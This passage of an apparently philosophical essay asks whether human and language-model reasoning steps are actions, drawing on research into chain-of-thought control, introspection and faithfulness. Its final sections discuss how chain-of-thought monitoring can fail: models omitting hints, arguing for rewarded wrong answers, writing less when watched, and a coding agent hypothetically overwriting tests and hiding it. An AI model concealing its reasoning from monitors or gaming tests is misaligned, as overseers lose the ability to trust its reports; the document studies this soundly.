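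The two sides could agree on most of what happens in the brain. Carruthers thinks mind-wandering seems passive because the person doesn't know why her thoughts changed direction, whereas Metzinger thinks a lack of awareness is part of what makes it passive. Carruthers also uses a broad notion of action that doesn't require a belief and a desire behind each act. Wu's definition counts a change of topic as passive if no intention influenced it, even if the change serves the person's interests. *The Philosophy of Mind-Wandering*, by Irving and Evan Thompson, rejects both Metzinger's and Carruthers's definitions and defines mind-wandering as unguided thinking. Irving's test still fits both sides' best examples, because the thought of the bill can reflect a real concern even though nothing keeps the person's attention on it.

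### Drawing a conclusion

Reasoning is harder to classify, partly because so much of it is quick. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) gives the example of waking up and recalling that it rained last night. You know that if it rained, the streets are wet, so you conclude that they are wet. This takes almost no effort or attention, but Boghossian still calls it a voluntary mental action.

Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, argues that inferring must be something you do and could have done differently. His argument starts from what we want the idea of inference to do. When you infer, you make your premises your reason for believing the conclusion. Others can then assess whether your belief rests on good or bad reasons, and can hold you responsible for how well you reasoned. Digestion can also go well or badly, but you are not directly responsible for it, because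 you don't control it.

Boghossian contrasts inference with mere association. In his example, whenever a depressive in the style of Woody Allen thinks "I am having so much fun", he goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of its content. But the depressive hasn't inferred anything, and it would be odd to criticise him for a bad inference. Boghossian uses the example against Hilary Kornblith, who counts transitions between mental states as reasoning if they depend on the states' content.

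Boghossian thinks the depressive isn't inferring because the depressive doesn't take the first thought to support the second. Under his taking condition, anyone who infers takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. People choosing their shoes don't seem to think this. Boghossian answers that they take it tacitly, much as someone who once learned the steps for unlocking a phone now follows them while thinking about something else. He points out that "so" is always appropriate before the conclusion, and that children understand the word early on.

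Mark Richard suggests that we can be responsible for reasoning without performing it. When a light won't go on, you may find yourself believing that you pulled out the wire when you changed the bulb. You didn't produce the belief, but you can decide whether to keep it. Boghossian compares this to a manager who doesn't make a company's products but is responsible for letting faulty ones through. Boghossian objects that Richard's account makes you responsible for the belief but not for the reasoning that led to it. Also, to decide whether to keep the belief, you would have to reason explicitly about whether it follows, and you would be performing that reasoning.

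### The tortoise

The taking condition could make inference impossible. In an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles asks it to accept also that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The tortoise agrees, adds this to the premises, and still doesn't draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to ask for a further premise, and so on without end. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is just one more belief, the person choosing her shoes would also need a further belief each time and would never reach her conclusion.

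Boghossian distinguishes two regresses. One concerns how we come to take the premises to support the conclusion. If we did so by inference, that inference would require its own taking. He answers that in basic cases we have a vivid intellectual impression of the support rather than inferring it. The other concerns how the taking leads to the conclusion. If the taking is a general thought about what follows from what, we seem to need another inference to apply it to the case. He answers by comparing the reasoner to a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. She doesn't have to infer anything when the ball arrives.

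The comparison shows that a general state of mind can guide what we do without further reasoning. But the player's intention is a readiness to respond, and it is less clear that taking one thing to support another is also a readiness to respond. Other philosophers would give up the condition. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that treating inference as a process below the level of the person doesn't help as long as the condition stands, and concludes that we should drop the condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot plausibly account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference, and that we can understand inference without it.

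### Following a rule

Broome, in *Responses*, also treats reasoning as something we do, but explains it as following a rule. Seeing the sun set behind a tree on a hilltop might remind you that a building once stood there. One belief has then caused another, but you haven't reasoned. Broome says that when you reason, you follow a rule to operate on the contents of your attitudes, and so arrive at a new attitude. A disposition to follow the rule moves you from premises to conclusion. Because this disposition isn't another premise, the tortoise can't add it to the list of premises.

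Broome allows that this disposition may amount to an implicit belief that the premises imply the conclusion, but he denies that this belief makes the process reasoning. Suppose you have decided to collect money for the victims of a famine. You think a sponsored marathon would bring in the most, and you reason from your intention and this belief to an intention to run. A belief that linked only the contents of these attitudes could just as well lead you to predict that you will run, so it can't be what guides you to the intention.

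Someone can follow a rule only if she could also get it wrong, and this creates a problem that Broome takes from Wittgenstein. A pupil might answer "1004" when asked for 1000 + 2, and think this is how adding works. If her dispositions settle both what she answers and what seems right to her, she seems to have no standard to fall short of. Broome points out that people sometimes slip when they add up a long column of figures, and they check by adding it again. His solution is that the right answer by a person's own rule is the one she would reach most often if she repeated the sum several times. An answer can therefore seem right to her on one occasion and still be wrong by her own standard.

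Boghossian objects that people can be disposed to make mistakes, so on Broome's account someone who makes the same mistake every time would be correctly following a rule of her own. Broome accepts that people can reason by a "bent" rule, though this makes it hard to distinguish a bent rule from a persistent error. Boghossian also objects that a set of dispositions doesn't really guide reasoning. Broome replies that our circumstances and dispositions are all there is to explain anything we do, so if this rules out action in reasoning, it rules out all action.

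### Is concluding something we do?

Even if reasoning as a whole is active, its last step may not be. If you know that a shop is closed whenever its lights are off, and you then see that they are off, you can't help concluding that it is closed. David Owens therefore divides reasoning into active and passive parts. Kornblith goes further, saying that we can only direct our attention, after which our "inferential mechanisms" take over. Wu takes the milder view that deliberating is an action and judging is its automatic end, and he warns that we can overlook the action if we consider only the moment it ends.

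Jenkins, in *Reasoning and its limits*, argues that the reasons for denying that reasoning is action would also rule out walking and running. We may not intend each inference, but a runner doesn't intend each few centimetres either. We may be unable to avoid the conclusion at the last moment, but a sprinter in mid-stride can't stop immediately. Jenkins also rejects the requirement that we control our reasoning throughout. If controlling an action meant doing something else to control it, we would have to control that too, and so on. Jenkins holds that an action is an exercise of control, and that we need not also control it.

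He compares inferring to arriving. Both are over as soon as they begin, and given everything that has happened up to that moment, you can't fail to arrive. But arriving at the shops is still something you do, as part of walking there. Similarly, noticing Pierre come in isn't an action if you are staring idly at the door, but if you have been looking for him, spotting him is part of the action of finding him.

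The comparison also bears on Carruthers's claim that decisions are not actions. He cites an experiment in which people press one of two keys to report which way a field of dots is moving. Activity builds up in two competing groups of neurons, and the decision occurs when the activity in one group reaches a threshold. Carruthers considers this passive because it takes no significant time and nobody controls it. But taking no time can't be enough to make a decision passive, because arriving somewhere also takes no time and we can do it actively.

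If Jenkins is right, a conclusion is an action when it is part of a larger activity, as reaching an answer is part of working on a question. This less obviously covers Boghossian's example of waking up to wet streets, since the person wasn't trying to find anything out. Boghossian has to say that she had a tacit aim as well as a tacit view of what supports what.

### Talking to yourself

For many people, conscious deliberation takes place largely in words. Daniel Gregory argues that most inner speech is an automatic reaction. You see green leaves in a park, and the words "Spring's starting" come into your head. If you asked yourself why you said them, you would answer that you just did. Gregory adds that we don't control the process that forms such words, and that we don't try to produce them, since we never seem to fail. He makes an exception for cases in which you decide to say something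 to yourself, such as "Grass is green", and then say it.

Frankfort (2022), in *Action and Reaction*, agrees about the park but thinks Gregory leaves out the inner speech that matters most. Someone choosing from a menu may break off a conversation to ask herself whether the fish will be good so far from the sea, and whether the starter goes with the main course. She says these things in order to decide. A chain of automatic remarks can also end in a decision, as when "Spring's starting" reminds you of the bulbs you planted and you resolve to look at them. But unlike the diner, you weren't trying to decide anything when the chain began.

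Frankfort concludes that deliberating is a non-basic action, which we perform by saying sentences silently, and that saying those sentences is a basic action. We usually speak aloud without following any procedure for producing sentences, because we simply know how to speak. Speech scientists widely accept that silent speech uses the same motor planning system, which cancels the movements just before the person would make a sound. Frankfort sees no reason to treat silent speech differently. The diner doesn't need a separate intention for each sentence, just as someone who raises an arm to attract a waiter doesn't need a separate intention to raise it.

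The comparison with the waiter is not exact. Frankfort admits that processes outside the diner's control determine whether a useful sentence comes to her, and likens this to whether the waiter notices her raised arm. But the waiter responds after she raises her arm, whereas these processes produce the sentence itself. Wu's distinction offers a way around this difficulty, since the diner controls the sentence insofar as it is a question about the menu, while its exact wording is automatic.

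| Case | Widely accepted as action | Disputed | Not action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending | Directing attention, holding it and bringing it back | Noticing that it has strayed | Capture by a sudden noise |
| Imagining | Picturing something on purpose | The separate turns of a wandering mind | Unbidden images |
| Reasoning | Taking up a question and steering the search for an answer | Drawing the conclusion; quick everyday inferences | One thought merely setting off another |
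| Inner speech | Saying a sentence you have decided to say | The sentences in which you deliberate | Remarks that just come into your head |

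## Are a model's reasoning steps actions?

Engineers who train reasoning models call each token an action, a term with an exact meaning in reinforcement learning. That meaning is much less demanding than the tests philosophers use to decide whether a person has acted. A chain of thought can therefore consist of actions in the engineers' sense even if it is unclear whether any agent acted in the philosophers' sense.

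### Tokens as actions

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) apply this description to language. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. In a mathematics problem, the reward comes at the end and is 1 if a checker finds a correct solution. The policy is the network.

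Training tries to increase the expected reward *J*. This is the sum, over every output *o* the model could produce, of the probability *P*(*o*) times the reward *R*(*o*). A change in the weights affects only the probabilities, so the algorithm needs to know how each *P*(*o*) responds. Because ∇*P* = *P* ∇log *P*, it can estimate the answer by averaging over outputs that the model actually produces. The logarithm turns the product of the tokens' probabilities into a sum with one term per token. The result is the policy gradient:

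∇*J* = E[ *R* × Σₜ ∇log *π*(*aₜ* | *sₜ*) ]

Here *π*(*aₜ* | *sₜ*) is the probability the policy assigns to token *aₜ* in state *sₜ*, E is the average over attempts, and ∇ is the direction of weight change that increases a quantity fastest.

Suppose a model writes 400 tokens of reasoning and a correct 20-token answer. The sum then has 420 terms, all multiplied by the same reward, and the formula doesn't distinguish reasoning tokens from answer tokens. Algorithms often subtract the average reward of several attempts, which makes below-average attempts less likely, but this also affects every token in an attempt equally.

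The formula represents the computation that produces a token only as *π*. Training changes that computation by changing the weights, but the policy never selects an activation from a set of options. Hanna and Corrado make the same distinction when they contrast thinking as an action the policy selects, which is their subject, with earlier work on planning inside the policy's computation. In this formal sense, a model's reasoning consists of actions only when it is written out as a chain of thought.

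However, the line depends on how the engineer models the system. Hanna and Corrado mention research, going back to a 1982 hypothesis of Klopf's, that treats each neuron as a small reinforcement learning agent. If a language model were described this way, its unwritten reasoning would count as many actions, though nothing the model does would have changed. So the formal sense of "action" can't settle whether reasoning is action in the sense that matters for responsibility.

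### When thinking pays

Reasoning tokens receive no reward themselves, so it is not obvious why training for reward should produce them. Hanna and Corrado explain this by adding thought states and thought actions to the decision process. A thought action changes the agent's thought state but does not affect the world or receive a reward. In a language model, the thought state is the text the grader does not score, so the same token can be a thought action in one place and part of the answer in another.

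They also assume that each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor *γ* just below 1. Let *v* be the reward the agent can expect if it acts now, and *v*′ the reward it can expect if it acts after one more thought. The agent should think first if *γv*′ is greater than *v*. With *γ* = 0.9, *v* = 0.5 and *v*′ = 0.6, thinking first is worth 0.54, which is more than 0.5, so the agent should think. If another thought would then raise the expected reward to 0.65, thinking again would be worth only 0.585, which is less than the 0.6 now available from acting, so the agent should stop thinking and act.

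An agent with the best possible policy therefore never thinks, because it would already do the right thing in every state and thinking would only delay the reward. Thinking helps an agent that behaves better in some thought states than in others. In one of Hanna and Corrado's examples, an agent in a corridor walks away from its goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of training, it switches to the better thought state and then walks to the goal, but after ten rounds it walks to the goal without switching.

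Hanna and Corrado tested whether language models are in this position by asking 11 of them to add five four-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-7B got about 5% right when it had to answer immediately and 96% when the prompt also contained the running totals. Llama-2-7B went from 0% to 49%, and every other model improved too. But the researchers supplied the totals, so the models only had to add the last number. The experiment shows how much a good thought state improves accuracy, but not whether a model would have reached that state unaided.

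In another experiment, which involved no language, they trained a small network to imitate an agent that moved around a grid, outputting "A" before it headed for one corner and "B" before it headed for the opposite one. Outputting a letter had no effect on the grid. They then rewarded the network for visiting both corners in order. It learned to output "A", go to the first corner, output "B" and go to the second. A version that could not output letters learned far more slowly. The letters work like instructions from the network to itself. If selecting a useful thought were enough for mental action, this very small network would already be capable of mental action.

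### The value of a computation

By the early 1990s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald had developed a more general theory of when a machine should think. Their subject was metareasoning, or reasoning about which reasoning to do. They treated each computation as an action that uses resources, mainly time, but may lead the machine to a better choice. They defined a computation's value as the expected improvement in the choice minus the loss from using those resources.

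Suppose a machine must choose between option A, which is worth 10, and option B, which is worth 16 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 4. The expected value of B is 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 4 = 7, so without further computation the machine should take A. It can first compute what B is worth, but doing so reduces its final payoff by 1. If B is worth 16, the machine switches and gains 6; otherwise it keeps A and gains nothing. The computation is therefore worth 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 0.5, so the machine should do it. If the computation reduced the payoff by 2 instead, the machine should take A straight away.

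On this theory, a computation that can't change the choice has no benefit, however much it would reveal. If B could be worth 9 at most, finding out its exact value would waste time. The coding agent with three failing tests faces a similar problem when it has one plausible repair and could look for another. It should keep searching only if it might find a better repair and the improvement would justify the delay.

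Working out the value of a computation also takes computation, and if the machine had to evaluate that too, it would never begin. Russell and Wefald proposed using estimates that take little computation and consider one step at a time. A model may not need even these if reinforcement learning has favoured long chains of reasoning on hard problems and short ones on easy problems. It may then continue or stop at roughly the right time without representing the benefits and drawbacks of further reasoning at all.

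The theory fits written search better than search within the network's layers. In text, each further candidate takes more tokens, and the model could have answered instead. A standard transformer runs all its layers for every token, easy or hard. Comparing several rhymes within those layers takes no extra time, so the model doesn't have to decide whether the comparison is worthwhile. The network may still learn to use its fixed computation on one candidate rather than another, which would be a limited way of selecting computations.

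### Shaping the written reasoning to order

A model may select each token of its reasoning and still have little control over the reasoning's content or style. In a study published in March 2026, OpenAI tested how well 13 reasoning models could follow instructions about their chains of thought, an ability the researchers call controllability. Each of the more than 13,000 tasks combined a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to avoid certain relevant words or write only in lowercase. The score was the share of chains of thought that followed the instruction.

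The scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models generally understood the instruction, since they often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking it but continued anyway. Larger models did somewhat better, while longer reasoning made control worse. One small model's score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly.

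Part of the difficulty is in how the reasoning starts. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that two open models began their reasoning with "Okay" more than 99% of the time. An instruction that ruled this out, such as to write in capitals, reduced the probability of "Okay" by about one percentage point at most. Suitable openings became more likely but remained very rare. When the researchers banned the two usual openings, average compliance in one of the models, Qwen3-32B, rose from 0.08 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding an example of compliant reasoning to the prompt raised it to 0.49. Even a single suitable token at the start improved compliance substantially.

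These interventions mostly helped models add something to their reasoning or change its style. Leaving something out seems to be a separate ability. Across 12 models, those better at adding and restyling tended to be slightly worse at omitting, with an average correlation of −0.29. A single controllability score can hide this difference.

Six months after its first study, OpenAI reported much higher figures for a new model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares chains of similar length because longer chains are harder to control. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In its own test, UK AISI found 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, and also found that control weakened as the reasoning got longer.

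In one of OpenAI's examples, the models have to solve a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters in their reasoning. GPT-5.5 discusses at length how to obey but ends up reasoning normally. Astra alternates the letters from the first word and solves the problem in the same text. In another example, the models have to identify a historical official without reasoning about the question. Astra writes about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then gives the correct answer.

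On Wu's account, an event can be controlled in one respect and automatic in others. Someone doing long division may be unable to keep the word "remainder" out of her head, but she is still dividing. Similarly, GPT-5.5's reasoning may have been controlled as an attempt at the physics problem and automatic in its use of letters. The new results show that more features of the text can come under control, but not that earlier models controlled nothing, so they don't justify calling GPT-5.5's reasoning passive and Astra's an action. Astra's description of the mug shows only that it can write what it is asked to write, since the description did nothing obvious to produce the answer.

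### Thinking of one thing while writing another

To find out whether instructions can also direct unwritten reasoning, researchers need to know what the activations represent. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first recorded the activation pattern associated with a particular word. Lindsey then told several of Anthropic's Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In other runs, Lindsey told them not to think about the word.

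In every model, the activations resembled the word's pattern more closely when the model was told to think about the word. Promising a reward for thinking about it had a very similar effect. Sentences that only mentioned the word, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", made much less difference or none. In the two most capable models, the pattern faded before the last layer and so had practically no effect on what they wrote.

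In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a method that identifies words a model is disposed to say, now or later. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the method picked out "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". The model did a short calculation on request without writing any of it down.

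The models' control was imperfect. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to ignore something, it was less prominent than when they told models to concentrate on it, but more prominent than when nobody had mentioned it. People have the same trouble when asked not to think of a white bear. But Kowalski and colleagues found that models could suppress a named concept until it was as hard to detect as if it had never come up. The wording of the instructions may explain some of this difference, since it considerably affected Gurnee and colleagues' results.

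The effect may also have a simple cause. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* repeats Lindsey's experiment with 14 open models. The effect appeared in all of them, even one with only 270 million parameters (adjustable weights), and did not clearly vary with size. The researchers therefore suspect that it involves no self-monitoring. The instruction may tag the sentence as a place where the word is relevant, so that other parts of the network attend to the word there. This is a good reason not to credit the models with self-awareness, but a weaker reason to deny them control, because a person can also picture an aquarium when asked without monitoring her own mind.

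*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) reports a stricter test, modelled on neurofeedback. In some neurofeedback experiments, people watch a circle that grows or shrinks with a measure of their brain activity, and they learn to enlarge it without knowing what its size measures. The researchers made four language models repeat a fixed sentence 50 times and gave them a score after each repetition. The score depended on activations associated with, for example, positive sentiment. Since the sentence stayed the same, a model could not raise the score by choosing different words. On one set of sentences, the activations became more positive over time, but they did so even when the scores were random or rewarded negative sentiment. Some differences between the conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

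In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 42 scores. When the sentence was fixed, seven models showed no control. The other three models' scores differed by up to 2 points on a 100-point scale between instructions to raise and to lower them. When models could write their own sentences, one moved its score by 24 points. But models of similar skill could do about as well when writing sentences for a different model's activations, so success at this task didn't require access to a model's own activations.

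These results are compatible with Lindsey's if we remember Davidson's man at the light switch, who did one thing intentionally and another unintentionally with the same movement. A person who imagines a lemon also changes the firing of many neurons, but not intentionally. If you showed her a number and asked her to raise it, she might not know how. Aoki's models had only a number, whereas Lindsey's had a word to think about. This can't be the whole explanation, because telling models how the score worked rarely helped them in Baldelli and colleagues' fixed-sentence test. However, most of those 42 scores measured abstract properties of the activations, so explaining them wouldn't help a person much either.

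### Whether there is an agent

An action needs an agent, and philosophers disagree about whether any AI system is one. Butlin (2024) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learning systems can meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those that search ahead using a model of their environment can even act for reasons. Internal search would then help to make a system an agent in a fuller sense.

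Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes describing a system's agency along several dimensions instead of giving a single verdict. These are how goal-directed and autonomous the system is, and how far it can affect its surroundings directly, plan for the long term and act for reasons. A coding agent would rate higher than a chatbot on its ability to affect its surroundings, even if both ran on the same network. According to *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), agency is also a matter of degree, and an AI system has it to the extent that it adapts its actions as if it had beliefs and goals. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, likewise write that developers increasingly rely on AI systems' capacity to exercise some degree of agency.

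Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current systems have genuine agency, partly on the grounds that these systems work within the rigid limits of pre-programmed objectives and don't truly pursue goals in their environment. Van Lier (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, argued that language models were not yet agents but might become part of one if developers combined them with a suitable architecture and additional modules. Developers have since given models memory and tools, so van Lier's conclusion may not apply to today's coding agents.

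*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. It considers an argument that a model's words can refer to things because the model relies on a mapping between its internal states and the world. Even if this argument is right, the model need not be using the mapping intentionally. So a chain of thought can be about the failing tests without being something the model does.

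The objection about pre-programmed objectives is less persuasive. People don't choose all their goals either, and on Wu's account the origin of an intention doesn't decide whether something is an action. A coding agent can also take on a goal from a user's message that no programmer anticipated. The deeper disagreement is about whether an agent must really have goals, or need only behave and be organised internally as if it did. Anyone who requires something more, such as consciousness, will say that nothing a current model does is an action, unless the model turns out to be conscious. For everyone else, whether a reasoning step is an action depends on the details of how models reason.

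### Stopping and guiding

The easiest test of whether a reasoning step is an action is whether the model can stop it. Written reasoning passes this test. A model can end its chain of thought at any point by writing the token that closes it, and training can make it do so when further thought no longer helps. OpenAI also found that Astra wrote much less reasoning, and sometimes none, when told that a monitor was reading it. A model can't stop its unwritten reasoning within a single forward pass, because every layer runs and nothing in the network can halt the process. From one token to the next, its unwritten reasoning can drop a topic, though not always completely.

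Reasoning passes the test of guidance only if something keeps it on course. The model that solved the coffee-bean riddle, for example, dropped the guesses that didn't fit the clues. Chains of thought often contain such corrections, which make them more like the crossword solver's thinking than like a wandering mind. A chain that repeats itself or drifts from the problem would not pass. So it makes more sense to ask about a particular stretch of reasoning than about models' written reasoning in general.

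Claude 3.5 Haiku's planned rhymes suggest that some unwritten reasoning is also guided. But Gurnee and colleagues found that instructions could affect only a small part of what the activations represent. This part also largely determined what the model reported. In one experiment, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Replacing this part of the representation with the corresponding part for another item made the new item one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest, which makes up most of the representation, did so in only 5%.

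That division resembles Peacocke's distinction between mental action and mental activity. The calculation Claude Sonnet 4.5 did while copying a sentence counts as mental action. Most of the computation behind an ordinary token, such as working out the grammar of a sentence, is probably only mental activity.

### Can a trained disposition replace an intention?

The test of intention is the hardest to apply. Reinforcement learning gives a model dispositions, such as a tendency to check its arithmetic. These might seem to function as intentions, since Broome explains human reasoning by a disposition to follow a rule.

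A disposition alone, however, is not enough to make a reasoning step an action. The models that began with "Okay" had a very strong disposition to write that word, even when the user had asked for something incompatible with it. This looks more like a verbal tic than something done on purpose. Training may have produced the disposition because it was useful, but that wouldn't make the behavior intentional. Natural selection explains why our pupils narrow in bright light, and we don't narrow them intentionally.

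But not every step of an action needs its own intention, as Jenkins's runner and Frankfort's diner illustrate. Once something has set the aim, skill can guide the steps. A trained disposition could guide a model's steps in the same way, provided that something else represents what the model is trying to do on this occasion.

If a coding agent writes in its reasoning that it will check how the software handles dates, and this sentence leads it to open the relevant file, the sentence has two of the main functions of an intention. It settles what to do next and guides the steps that follow. There is some evidence of a counterpart in unwritten reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence, they found "orange" in its activations, along with "thinking" and "imagery", which describe the task itself. If the representations of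 "thinking" and "imagery" help to keep the fruit in mind, they are close to what Peacocke calls a controlling representation. The researchers could test this by suppressing them and checking whether "orange" disappears too.

If intention is defined by its function, a model that follows its own written plan passes the test for action, and a few cases of unwritten reasoning may pass too. The individual steps can come from dispositions instead of separate intentions, but an aim must still connect them. Philosophers who think an intention must belong to a subject with a point of view will not count even the written plan as an intention.

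### Asking for reasons

A language model gives a fluent reply whenever we ask for its reasons, so the reply alone proves little. Asking is appropriate only if the model has settled a question, and the answer is informative only if it depends on how the model settled that question.

Lindsey tested something close to this. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its response with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident. Lindsey then inserted the activation pattern for "bread" at the point where the model read the sentence, before the response. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as its own much more often. Inserting the pattern after the response did not have this effect.

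When the model answers, it draws on a record of what it was going to say, not only on whether the word is plausible. This record is more like a prediction of its next word than a decision to say it, but it lets the model distinguish, unreliably, between what it wrote and what someone else wrote for it. The model was much worse at explaining itself, and when the inserted pattern led it to accept "bread", it also made up a reason why the word had occurred to it.

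## Is the written reasoning the thinking itself or an account of it?

When Lindsey's model made up a reason for having said "bread", it was explaining a word that was already on the page. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it may be the reasoning that produces the answer. But the answer may also be determined before the model writes the chain of thought, which would then only be an explanation of it.

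Someone overseeing a model can't be sure whether the model does its work in the written reasoning or only reports on it there. Suppose two pupils hand in the same page of long division, but one worked the sum out on the page and the other copied a neighbour's answer and then filled in the lines above it. The first pupil's page is part of what the pupil did, so a slip in it is a slip in the division. The second pupil's page is only a claim about what the pupil did, and the teacher has to decide whether to believe it. Likewise, reading a model's reasoning is a way of overseeing its conduct if the model does its work in the text, but if the text is a report, the overseer is judging testimony, which can be incomplete or false.

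### Computation and rationalisation

Emmons and colleagues drew this distinction for language models in 2025, contrasting chains of thought that serve as computation with those that serve as rationalisation. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) recounts Emmons and colleagues' argument that monitoring had failed in earlier studies because the models didn't need a chain of thought for the tasks. The models could compute the answer first and justify it in the text afterwards. Emmons and colleagues argued that if a model can't reach the answer without the text, a monitor can learn from the text what the model is doing.

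The main reason to expect written reasoning to be part of the computation on hard tasks is that a transformer needs its text as working memory. Korbak and colleagues add a second claim, that people can by default understand the text, and call the combination the externalised reasoning property. The need for working memory follows from how transformers work, but the text is readable only because models learn in pre-training to use words much as people do. Nothing in the architecture prevents a model from giving its words meanings that nobody else could decode.

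Models also write down reasoning that they could have done internally. A monitor can use this tendency, but a model could drop it and still perform the task. Monitoring is more dependable if the misbehaviour itself requires written reasoning, and how much serious misbehaviour does is an open question. The coding agent with three failing tests needs very little thought to overwrite a test file, but it would need much more to keep the deception consistent across a large project and several reports to the user. Even when misbehaviour requires written reasoning, only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, and that part could be harmless.

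### Spoiling a step

One way to test whether a model relies on its written steps is to alter one and see how the model continues. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that small open models had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, for instance by changing a number or inserting a confident false statement. They then deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer.

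Google's Gemma-2-9B followed the error in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic problems, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning puzzles. Its ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it followed errors more often on the sets where it was less accurate. The kind of error also differed, because the researchers at first altered numbers only in the school problems. But when they altered numbers in multistep arithmetic from the hardest set, the model followed the error 64.5% of the time.

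Jia and Mu conclude that the written reasoning goes from decorative to load-bearing as tasks get harder. The claim that models use the text on hard tasks is well supported, because a model that follows a false step to a false answer must be using that step. The claim that the text is decorative on easy tasks is less certain. Someone who sees "4 + 3 = 8" in her notes and carries on with 7 has still used her notes. Similarly, Gemma's recovery from an error showed that it could do without that step, but not that the rest of the text was unused. Models may also follow errors more often on harder tasks because they are less likely to recognise a mistake in a problem they barely understand. A third model, trained specifically to reason, followed errors less often overall.

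### Slipping the model a hint

Even when a model uses its chain of thought to reach an answer, the chain of thought may leave out something that influenced the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the extent that it states what actually influenced the answer. To measure faithfulness, they need to know at least one of these influences, so they usually introduce one themselves.

In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were correct and some deliberately wrong. In one, the researchers told the model that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, and in another they put the answer in what looked like the question's metadata. In a more worrying one, they told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave it the answer and let it decide whether to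 use it. They checked that the models used the hints, then looked for any mention of them in the chain of thought. Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%.

The chains of thought that omitted the hints were substantially longer than those that included them, so the models weren't leaving the hints out to save space. Anthropic also trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its written reasoning would include more of its thinking there. Mentions of the hint became more common at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

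In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases. Instead, they often argued for the wrong answer. For example, when asked which of four things increases cancer risk and given a hint pointing to fish, a model might argue at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

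*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability? (2025)* objects to treating every omission of this kind as unfaithfulness, because doing so assumes that a network's computation can be turned into a neat step-by-step story. Someone swayed by an expert's opinion may also leave the expert out when she explains her reasons, and she may still have relied on each reason she gives. This is a fair defence of a model that says too little, but not of one that invents a case for fish, like the pupil who filled in the working after copying the answer.

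### What a detector can learn from an unfaithful text

Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, examined whether this explained the result. It first repeated an earlier version of the experiment, from Anthropic's safety report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and got much the same figures. It then changed the questions and the hints.

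METR replaced the multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the right answer. Without any hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 52 of 198 science questions wrong on its first attempt, then got 16 of those 52 right on its second. So a model that switches to the correct answer after seeing a hint may not have used the hint. METR instead used mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and kept only those the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then solved one of these after seeing a hint, it had almost certainly used the hint.

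The original hints were also trivial to understand. The researchers wrote 131 clues, ranging from a plainly stated answer to small puzzles. One was an email exchange about a donkey eating a piece of pasta, in which the answer was the solution to the riddle plus four. To find out which clues required written reasoning, the researchers asked each model to decode them without a chain of thought. In 21,272 runs with clues the models couldn't decode this way, the researchers found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it had worked it out.

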